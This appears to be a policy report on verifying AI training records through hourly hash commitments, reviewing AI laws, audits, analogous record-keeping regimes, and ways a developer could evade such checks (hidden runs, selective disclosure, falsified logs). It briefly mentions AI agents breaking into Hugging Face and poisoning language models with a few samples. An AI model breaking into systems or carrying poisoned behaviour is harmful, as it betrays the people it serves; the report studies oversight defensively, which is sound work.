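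If the connection fails, the developer should send the root as soon as it can, and the regulator should record when it arrived. If the root for hour 412 arrives at hour 418, the developer could have changed that hour's records during the six-hour delay, whatever time it wrote in the header.

The regulator and the developer can agree in advance how many late roots are acceptable. If 1% of sends fail for ordinary reasons, the example would have about 22 late roots, and more than 35 would be very unlikely. But a limit on the total wouldn't stop a dishonest developer, which needs only a few late roots, at the hours it wants to change. The regulator should therefore make late hours much more likely to be drawn for re-execution.

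A developer can also lose checkpoints that it has promised to keep. The run in *FlashNext-RL* saves full checkpoints in about 70 seconds to a disk inside the training machine, but they are lost if the machine is replaced. HobbyLM's developer ran out of local disk space when uploads stopped, and now deletes a local checkpoint only after the upload has succeeded. A developer that commits its logs should likewise keep each checkpoint until the regulator has acknowledged the root and announced the draw, and should copy any selected checkpoint to a second location. If a selected checkpoint still goes missing, the verifier can re-run the training from the last weekly checkpoint, and the developer should pay for the extra days.

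## What AI laws, auditors and older record-keeping rules require

No AI law in force in late 2026 appears to require developers to commit their training records to an outside party during a run, or to send anyone a hash of them. The closest rules require developers to document their models and keep those documents, mostly on their own premises.

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already apply. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois SB 315 requires outside audits from 1 January 2028. In September 2026, six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord.

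| Rule | What the developer must keep | Who holds it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Technical documentation, including training methods and data | The developer, and its EU representative if it is based elsewhere | 10 years after release |
| California SB 53 | The full text of anything it redacts from published safety documents | The developer | 5 years |
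| New York RAISE Act | The same | The developer | 5 years |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus each year's audit report | The developer; the state gets a redacted report | 5 years; audit reports while a model is deployed plus 5 years |
| White House accord | Nothing specific | Nobody specified | No period |

### Documentation under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act has the most detailed rules about training. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) to write technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation must describe the training methods, the main design choices, what the training optimizes and where the data came from. A developer that used reinforcement learning would have to say so. This is the only rule in the table that would directly get the regulator in the opening example an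 answer.

But the developer can write the document after the run, from files that it alone controls. Article 91 lets the Commission request further information to check compliance, which could include the logs. Under Article 101 it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect or misleading information. These powers discourage lying, but they don't help the Commission determine when a log was written.

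The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, goes slightly further. Its signatories promise to check the integrity of their documentation and protect it from unintended alteration. Hashes kept inside the company would help fulfil that promise, but the promise does not cover a company that deliberately alters its own records.

The AI Office has to read the documentation, so a hash can't replace it. A hash would be a useful supplement, especially with a qualified timestamp.

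Two existing EU duties would make it easier to add commitments. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10<sup>25</sup> training operations. It usually knows this before the run ends because it has to book the computers in advance, so the Commission could ask for a series of hashes to begin with that notice. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, who keeps the documentation available to the authorities. The representative could hold the hashes too, but it acts for the developer and may be its subsidiary.

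The example run from the previous section would fall under the notification duty. Training 400 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. This assumes the model uses all its weights for every token.

Early compliance has been weak even with duties already in force. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers to publish a summary of their training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none by March 2026. Four of the five summaries available for review met the Act's standard, including those for the open models SmolLM and Apertus, so small teams were able to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could not enforce the duty until August 2026.

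### State laws in the United States

Laws in California, New York and Illinois regulate models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold, so none of the three would cover the example run. The count includes reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning. A developer near the threshold therefore has to know how many operations each used, but none of these laws requires it to keep the logs that would prove the count.

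Every covered developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, and large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a safety framework. New York and California require the same documents, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The report must give the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. Developers do not have to describe in the report how they trained the model.

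The duty to keep records is just as narrow. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details from its published documents, but must keep the redacted information for five years. The laws don't require the developer to print a salted hash of each missing passage beside the gap, though they permit it. This would take almost no effort, and an attorney general who obtained the full text four years later could use the hash to confirm that it was the passage the developer had removed.

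These laws also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. A record committed during the run would help an honest developer use that exemption, because it would show what the developer's logs contained when it made the statement.

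A duty to commit training logs would also be easiest to create in New York. The act sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and lets it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. The office could plausibly use this power to require hourly roots without a new law, though a developer might argue in court that a hash conveys no information and so is not a report. Large developers must already give the office a disclosure statement that names the company and its owners, but they do not have to register individual training runs.

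### Audits

Earlier versions of the New York and California laws required independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an annual audit in New York and a right for two state bodies to see unredacted safety protocols. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the final version omitted the audit. The California Legislature removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030 from SB 53 before passing it.

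The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its safety framework and the law's other rules. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, but the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

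Those restrictions make hashes particularly useful, because an auditor who can't take a copy of a log could still keep its root. In the next audit, the same firm or a successor could ask for the log again and check it against that root. The auditor's report must describe the information the auditor reviewed, so it could include the root. The developer must publish the report with appropriate redactions.

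A yearly audit is too infrequent to serve as the only commitment, because the 90-day run in the example could start and finish between two visits. The audit also covers compliance with the safety framework, so an auditor might never need to open a training log.

The state would see even less, because it receives the redacted report and, according to DLA Piper (2026), no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. DLA Piper also mentions a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, among proposals for independent audits elsewhere.

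California adopted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", but explicitly does not require any developer to hire one. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

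The agency must consult working groups and could add training commitments to its criteria. However, the criteria in SB 813 concern risks from a model "in operation", so the groups may give little attention to training. Developers would have some incentive to cooperate, because a court hearing a claim that a model caused harm must treat a completed audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

### The White House accord

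On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and report to an independent committee of the board.

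Monitoring during training produces the kind of records that a developer could commit. The accord doesn't require companies to keep these records or show them to anyone in their original form. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards and could use those meetings to agree on a common format for commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. It also says Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the accord's principles.

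Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials met an August deadline to complete a separate federal framework for evaluating models before release, but would not say what it contains. The framework might mention training records, but it is voluntary, so it could not oblige a developer to commit them.

### Who could receive the hashes

Holding the hashes costs little. The recipient mostly needs to exist for a decade, keep the series private and have no reason to swap one root for another. Opening the records and re-running parts of the training take much more money and skill.

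Of the American candidates to receive the commitments, New York's regulatory office has the most secure funding, because large developers must pay its running costs in proportional shares. It will already receive a summary of internal risk assessments every three months. The act exempts only incident reports and risk assessments from public records requests, so a rule on commitments should also exempt the hashes, whose timing is sensitive. The AI Office in Brussels has stronger legal powers to demand the logs behind the hashes. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in Washington evaluates early versions of models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, but it does so under agreements with the companies.

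An auditor would be a reasonable keeper of the hashes if its contract covered the whole run. In both Illinois and California, the developer pays its auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Illinois also bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. California requires designated organizations to be free of the developer's control and can withdraw a designation over poor documentation or cybersecurity lapses. A developer that changes auditors should have to transfer the hashes to the new firm and leave a copy with the old one.

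Outside evaluators test finished models, often with little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that at least 20 are often necessary. Evaluators could still hold hashes despite short access, because a program can receive a root hash every hour without anyone visiting the company. But they would not have time to do much with an opened record.

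**An evaluator inside the company.** In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would work there with employee-like access. An embedded evaluator could watch the training software write its logs, compute the roots independently and ask about jobs that never appear in the record. None of the other candidates could do this. But Accenture is also a business partner that promotes Anthropic's tools, and NPR found that neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. It is unclear from Illinois' definitions whether such a partnership would count as a financial interest.

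Nonprofit evaluators have conflicts of interest too. METR, which measures how well models do long tasks, takes no payment from AI companies but has disclosed that free computing and access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies.

A timestamping service is the most independent candidate because it needs nothing from the developer except, at most, a fee. It also does the least, since it won't detect a missing hour of logs.

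Because the candidates have different strengths, the best arrangement is probably to use several. An embedded evaluator could compute each root, a timestamping service could date it, and a regulator could keep the numbered series and decide what to open. An evaluator who later wanted to help the developer couldn't replace an old root, because two other parties would have the original.

### TRACE records what a system ran

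Standards for recording how AI systems behave in use are further along. TRACE, an open specification that the Linux Foundation took on in August 2026, defines a signed record of an AI agent's activity. The record covers the software that ran, the policies in force, the types of data involved and the tools the agent used (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Special hardware authenticates the record, and TRACE uses the SCITT design to anchor records in a transparency log. The confidential computing company OPAQUE developed the specification with support from AMD, Intel and Microsoft.

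A TRACE record of an agent at work would not show whether its developer had used reinforcement learning six months earlier. But if the record included a hash of the model's weights, customers who use the model over the internet could compare that hash with the last committed checkpoint without receiving the weights.

### Stockbrokers' records

American stockbrokers have had to protect electronic records against alteration since 1997, under Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). At first the rule required storage that nobody could rewrite or erase. In 2022 the SEC added an alternative, a system that logs every change and deletion, when it happened and who made it, in enough detail to re-create the original record. Firms keep some records for three years and others for six.

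The firm keeps the records and must arrange for an outside party or one of its own senior officers to promise to give them to regulators. The rule does not require firms to send the SEC a hash, and sending one would not satisfy it, because examiners need the records themselves.

Even locked storage would be a large improvement on the mutable trackers that most AI developers use. It preserves the original files but depends on the firm, or its cloud provider, operating it honestly. A hash reveals a change but can't restore the original. A developer could keep its hourly files in locked storage and send the root hashes to outside parties, which would make it much less likely to face an investigation with a hash that doesn't match its files and no explanation.

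The brokers' regulators also have better evidence to check the records against, because customers, exchanges and the firm on the other side of a trade all have their own accounts of it. Even so, enforcement has taken sustained effort. In 2016 FINRA, the industry's own regulator, fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for keeping records in a form that could be altered. In 2022 the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 firms, largely because their staff had discussed business in text messages on personal phones, which never entered locked storage.

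### Clinical trial registers

Medical trial registration is closer to training commitments, because researchers file their plans with an outside party before they know the results. A trial's entry in a public register names its primary outcome, the main thing the researchers will measure, such as deaths within a year. Without a filed plan, researchers could measure 20 things and present whichever came out well as the one they had meant to study. Since 2005 a group of leading medical journals has refused to publish trials unless the organizers registered them before enrolling the first patient. This is somewhat like a browser rejecting an unlogged certificate.

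Filing trial plans did little to hold researchers to them before anyone compared the plans with the published papers. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) compared the papers from 102 trials with the plans that researchers had given to Danish ethics committees in 1994 and 1995. In 62% of the trials, the papers changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome. Of the 49 researchers who replied when asked about unreported outcomes, 42 denied that there were any, although the documents showed otherwise.

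Public registration did not stop trials from changing their primary outcomes. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues, 2009) covers 323 published trials. Only 147 had been registered with a clear primary outcome before the trial ended, and in 31% of those the published outcome differed from the registered one. Where the effect of the change could be judged, it usually favoured a statistically significant result.

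Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, then checked every trial published in five leading journals over several weeks and wrote to the journal whenever a paper departed from its plan without saying so. Of 67 trials, 58 (87%) needed a letter. This rate is higher than Mathieu's partly because the project also counted secondary outcomes. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters, and the editors of one, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, disputed the project's method. Researchers may have good reasons to change an outcome, and the project objected only to undisclosed changes.

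These journals had endorsed the reporting standards, and their editors could have looked up each plan in a few minutes. A regulator that collects roots but never asks for an opening would be in a similar position. Software can check a file against its root, but somebody still has to compare the opened file with what the developer told the public. The simplest safeguard is to require one opening at each model release. The developer would reveal the configuration and the list of reinforcement learning environments, and the regulator would compare them with the transparency report that the state laws already require.

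## What a complete and punctual series of hashes does not show

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters for 90 days and declares the run as pretraining. It then spends ten days teaching the model to summarize documents and declares this as narrow fine-tuning. It sends the regulator all 2,400 hourly roots on time.

When pretraining ends, the developer also copies the weights to a second cluster, where 512 GPUs train the copy by reinforcement learning for three weeks, until it can complete long computer tasks without help. The developer declares none of this. It releases the summarizing model and keeps the other for its own engineers.

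In October the regulator asks whether the developer used reinforcement learning to make the model act on its own. The developer says no and opens its records. All 2,400 roots match, and the configuration lists no reward function or environments. A verifier re-runs 29 randomly chosen hours and reaches the committed weights each time. The last committed checkpoint has the same hash as the released model. Everything in the record is true, and the developer's answer is true if "the model" means the released one.

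The record's links point only backward, so the regulator can trace a model in the record to its random starting weights but can't use the links to find the copy or anything else the developer later made from a given checkpoint. The regulator would have to ask about every model descended from that checkpoint and check the answer against evidence from outside the record.

### An unedited log can still have entries missing

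Halo-record, a free program by Brian Kuan, logs each action of an AI agent as one line in a hash chain. PyPI's *halo-record*, the program's download page, warns that a chain kept by its own operator can show that nobody has edited or reordered the records, but not that the log is complete. The operator could delete a bad day's records and recompute the chain, or never write them. The page suggests having an outside witness hold the record count and the latest hash. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article from August 2026, adds that a witness run by the operator proves nothing to the operator's customers.

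A witness can detect that a row was deleted but not that it was never logged, although the download page presents the witness as the answer to both problems. The hash chain of the four-row log from the first section ends in 477, so the witness holds the row count, 4, and the final hash, 477. If the developer then deletes the row for step 3000 and recomputes the chain, the log has three rows and ends in 108, and neither number matches. But if the developer never logged that row, the witness would have received 3 and 108 in the first place.

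A regulator that expects a root hash every hour can also notice some omissions, because it knows how many hashes should arrive and training steps are numbered consecutively. But it doesn't know how many runs to expect, so it could miss a run that was left out entirely.

### Runs that nobody declared

**Registration before the start.** If developers had to register every run above a certain size before it started, failing to register one would be a violation whatever the run was for. The developer in the example could not then excuse the copy as an experiment outside the scope of the record. This duty wouldn't reveal a hidden run, so it would help only if one came to light some other way.

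The size limit has to leave room for small experiments. Nguyen and colleagues let scientists explore without recording anything, because they can't know the right training procedure until they have tried a few. SciCheck therefore can't show how a scientist arrived at a blueprint. A limit of 10,000 GPU-hours would allow a good deal of exploration and still be far below the 258,000 GPU-hours of the hidden run.

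A regulator could also require every released model to match the last checkpoint of a registered run. Similarly, Liu and Sharma's verifier rejects a model whose weights it can't find in the chain. The developer in the example couldn't release its autonomous model under this rule without exposing the hidden run.

This safeguard probably takes the least work, because the regulator only has to compare two hashes. It should apply to every version, since a developer can replace the weights without changing the model's name. For models that customers can reach only over the internet, a cloud platform or an auditor would have to make the comparison. The rule doesn't help with models that the developer never releases.

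**Accounting for all computing.** Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how a data center could show that it had no room for a forbidden run:

1. The operator keeps a register of what its chips are doing.
2. A verifier re-runs part of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust.
3. The operator shows that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

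Suppose the developer has 10,000 GPUs, which provide 28.8 million GPU-hours in 120 days. The declared pretraining run uses 4.4 million GPU-hours, or 15%. To rule out a second run of that size, the developer has to account for 85% of its GPU-hours. The hidden reinforcement learning run uses 0.9%, so ruling it out means accounting for more than 99.1%. Idle time, crashes and small tests would make this very hard even for an honest developer.

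The method is therefore much better at ruling out large pretraining runs than at ruling out post-training. Scher and Thiergart focus on pretraining and write that agreements may later have to cover post-training as well. They also call a data center that both sides trust "a tall order".

The developer could leave a whole cluster out of its accounts, but the inspectors in Shavit's plan choose chips from a register of owners, not from those accounts. If the 512 GPUs were among 10,000 registered ones and saved snapshots at the rate in the plan, 51 random inspections would have a 90% chance of finding a piece of the copy's weights. The developer would then have to explain those weights.

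Shavit expects a register would be feasible for new chips, since fewer than two dozen factories could make them in 2023. The register would record each chip's first owner and every resale. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers. Developers may be able to spread a training run over many small sites, and satellite images probably can't distinguish AI data centers from others. However, governments may be unable to locate many of the chips already sold.

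Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective, and note that these methods can test many kinds of claims. Several engineers would probably know about a three-week run on 512 GPUs, and the committed record would make their testimony easier to check. For example, an employee might hand over the copy's configuration file, which identifies its starting checkpoint, and the regulator could look for that checkpoint in the record.

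### Several committed runs and one on show

A developer might commit hashes of the logs from several runs and later reveal only the logs that support its account. If it sent the hashes to different recipients, or to a timestamping service that doesn't record who its clients are, the regulator wouldn't know that the other runs existed.

The regulator can issue the run numbers itself and require a final status for each. A developer that has been issued numbers 1 to 14 then can't present run 9 as its only attempt. SciCheck's ledger serves the same purpose, as does Liu and Sharma's register of attempts.

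The number of attempts also affects how much evidence a passed check provides. If a check catches a dishonest run 95% of the time, one dishonest run in 20 will pass on average. A regulator that sees only the passing run will take it for an honest one, because it won't see the failures that a full list of runs would show.

SCITT, a design for logs of signed statements, became an internet standard this year (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*). It gives each statement a subject identifier so that readers can collect everything filed about one item. The party that makes the statement defines the identifier, so a developer could file related training runs under unrelated names. A log for training runs would work better if the regulator assigned the identifiers.

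A large developer might register hundreds of runs, far more than a regulator can examine. The matching rule identifies the run that produced the released model, so the developer can't choose which run to open. The regulator should also open a few randomly chosen runs whose models were not released, since the developer would otherwise never have to explain those runs.

### Records that were false when written

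If the developer logs an invented number, the hash will still match the log. The main way to detect this is to re-run the training, which so far tests the weights more directly than the metrics. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that whenever the verifier re-runs a segment, it should also recompute the segment's statistics and compare them with the ones submitted, but they have not implemented this.

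Checking logged numbers by re-running part of the training would be particularly useful to a regulator, which is more likely to read loss and reward curves than weights. In the hourly schedule, re-running one hour would test about 64,000 logged numbers (64 steps with 1,000 numbers each). Recomputing a reward would be harder, because the verifier would also have to reproduce the environment that produced it.

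Re-execution tests only the hours that the verifier samples. Cankaya's network taps, or an evaluator inside the company who computes the roots independently, could make the record instead of the developer. They would cover every hour of the work they monitor, but would miss a cluster that the verifier didn't know about.

### Labels that misdescribe the work

Suppose the developer had declared its second run and labelled it "fine-tuning for office software". The label might be defensible, since the tasks could consist of filling in spreadsheets and sending email. But a model that learns to do such tasks for hours without help has also learned to act on its own, and a reader could not tell this from the label.

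Log operators don't check labels. In SCITT, the log service treats each statement as opaque, and the sender may encrypt it. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable". So the developer can't later deny to the regulator that it used the label, but somebody still has to compare the label with the reward code and the transcripts.

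That comparison is easier if the rules define categories by things a verifier can measure. For example, Shavit suggests a rule that limits the test scores of models trained with more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on writing code. A regulator could also use the transcripts to count the actions in each attempt. It would still have to decide how many actions amount to acting autonomously, and an honest developer might disagree with the number.

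Training Witnesses is weaker here than the other systems that re-run training, because its verifier needs only a hash of the training code. A regulator can't judge the label unless the developer also reveals the code.

### Records that disappear before anyone opens them

A hash can't restore a lost file. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kuan told Help Net Security that the attack involved about 17,600 actions over five days and that, according to Hugging Face, investigators could retrieve only some of the agents' logs. Committing those logs would have shown that the missing logs had existed, but not what they contained.

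Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as an indication of guilt, as auditors do in finance. A missing file is more ambiguous because disks fail. The regulator can allow for this by counting how many of the files it asks for are missing. Suppose it draws 29 hours at random and compares an honest developer, which has lost 0.5% of its hourly files by accident, with one that has destroyed 10% of them:

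| | At least one drawn file is missing | Two or more are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lost 0.5% by accident | 14% | 0.9% |
| Destroyed 10% | 95% | 80% |

If a single missing file counted as a failure, the honest developer would fail about one time in seven. A better rule would be to draw more files if one is missing and impose a penalty if two are. Neither rule would reliably catch a developer that had destroyed only the files from one short stage, so the regulator should also ask for some files by date, such as those around a change in configuration.

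The rules must also specify which records the developer has to keep. SciCheck and the hourly schedule both let the developer delete checkpoints that the draw didn't select, so a missing checkpoint usually isn't suspicious, but a missing metrics file is.

### Changes too small for the sample

Random checks are good at finding widespread cheating but are likely to miss a single important change. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that SciCheck would have a 1.5% to 12% chance of detecting one altered segment, depending on the length of the run. In the hourly schedule, with 29 of 2,160 hours re-run, the chance of checking one particular hour is 1.3%.

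Liu and Sharma cite 2025 research which found that the number of samples needed to poison a language model is nearly constant, so those samples make up a smaller share of the data in longer training runs. SciCheck re-runs a fixed number of segments, so it is less likely to hit one that contains them as runs get longer. Training Witnesses replays a fixed share of updates, so its chance of finding them doesn't fall, though the number of replays rises. Neither method would detect poisoned text that the developer had declared, because every replay would match, so someone would have to read the data to find it.

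*OVIG* prevents the company from choosing its data during the run, because the committee can work out in advance which data belongs to any interval. But the committee, too, checks only a sample.

A regulator can make up for a low chance of detection with a high penalty, as *OVIG* does with its deposit. If the chance is 1.3%, the penalty has to be about 75 times the developer's gain to make cheating unprofitable. The EU's AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of annual worldwide turnover, which is €600 million for a company with €20 billion a year. That fine would deter a developer from falsifying a single hour only if it gained less than about €8 million by doing so. Losing a license or a public contract could cost the developer more than the fine.

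More checking also helps, but re-running 10% of the hours in the example would cost about $1.8 million and still leave any given hour with a 90% chance of not being checked. It makes more sense to sample some hours more often than others, especially those with late roots, restarts or unusually large changes in the weights.

### How the systems compare

The table shows what an outside party would notice if each system worked as designed. "Some chance" means the result depends on a random draw or whether somebody asks for the right file. The column for public logs assumes each entry carries the developer's name. The hourly schedule includes registration, numbered runs and the matching rule. The table leaves out the AI laws because none of them provides for hashes.

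| | Timestamps | Public log | Shavit's inspections | SciCheck | Training Witnesses | Hourly schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared run, model released | Not caught | Not caught | Some chance | Not caught | Caught | Caught |
| Undeclared run, model kept in-house | Not caught | Not caught | Some chance | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
| Record false when written | Not caught | Not caught | Some chance | Some chance | Some chance | Some chance |
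| Several runs committed, one shown | Not caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Records lost or destroyed | Not caught | Some chance | Some chance | Some chance | Some chance | Some chance |
| Misleading label | Not caught | Not caught | Some chance | Some chance | Not caught | Some chance |
| Small change in a long run | Not caught | Not caught | Some chance | Some chance | Some chance | Some chance |

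Timestamping services and public logs can't detect false records because they have no access to the training. A public log can list everything a developer has filed, which can reveal that the developer chose among several committed runs. A timestamping service may not be able to reveal this, because it may not have a record of who its clients are. The other four systems can detect false records because someone repeats part of the computation, but none is certain to, because repeating all of it would take as much computing as the original training.

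The results for released models depend on whether anyone compares the weights with the record, which SciCheck as described doesn't require.

Of these systems, only Shavit's inspections might find an undeclared model that the developer keeps for itself, because the inspectors start from a list of chips rather than from what the developer has chosen to send. Shavit's plan also needs the most new infrastructure. Without such inspections, a regulator looking for the copy in the example would have to rely on cloud providers' records, visits to data centers and employees willing to talk.
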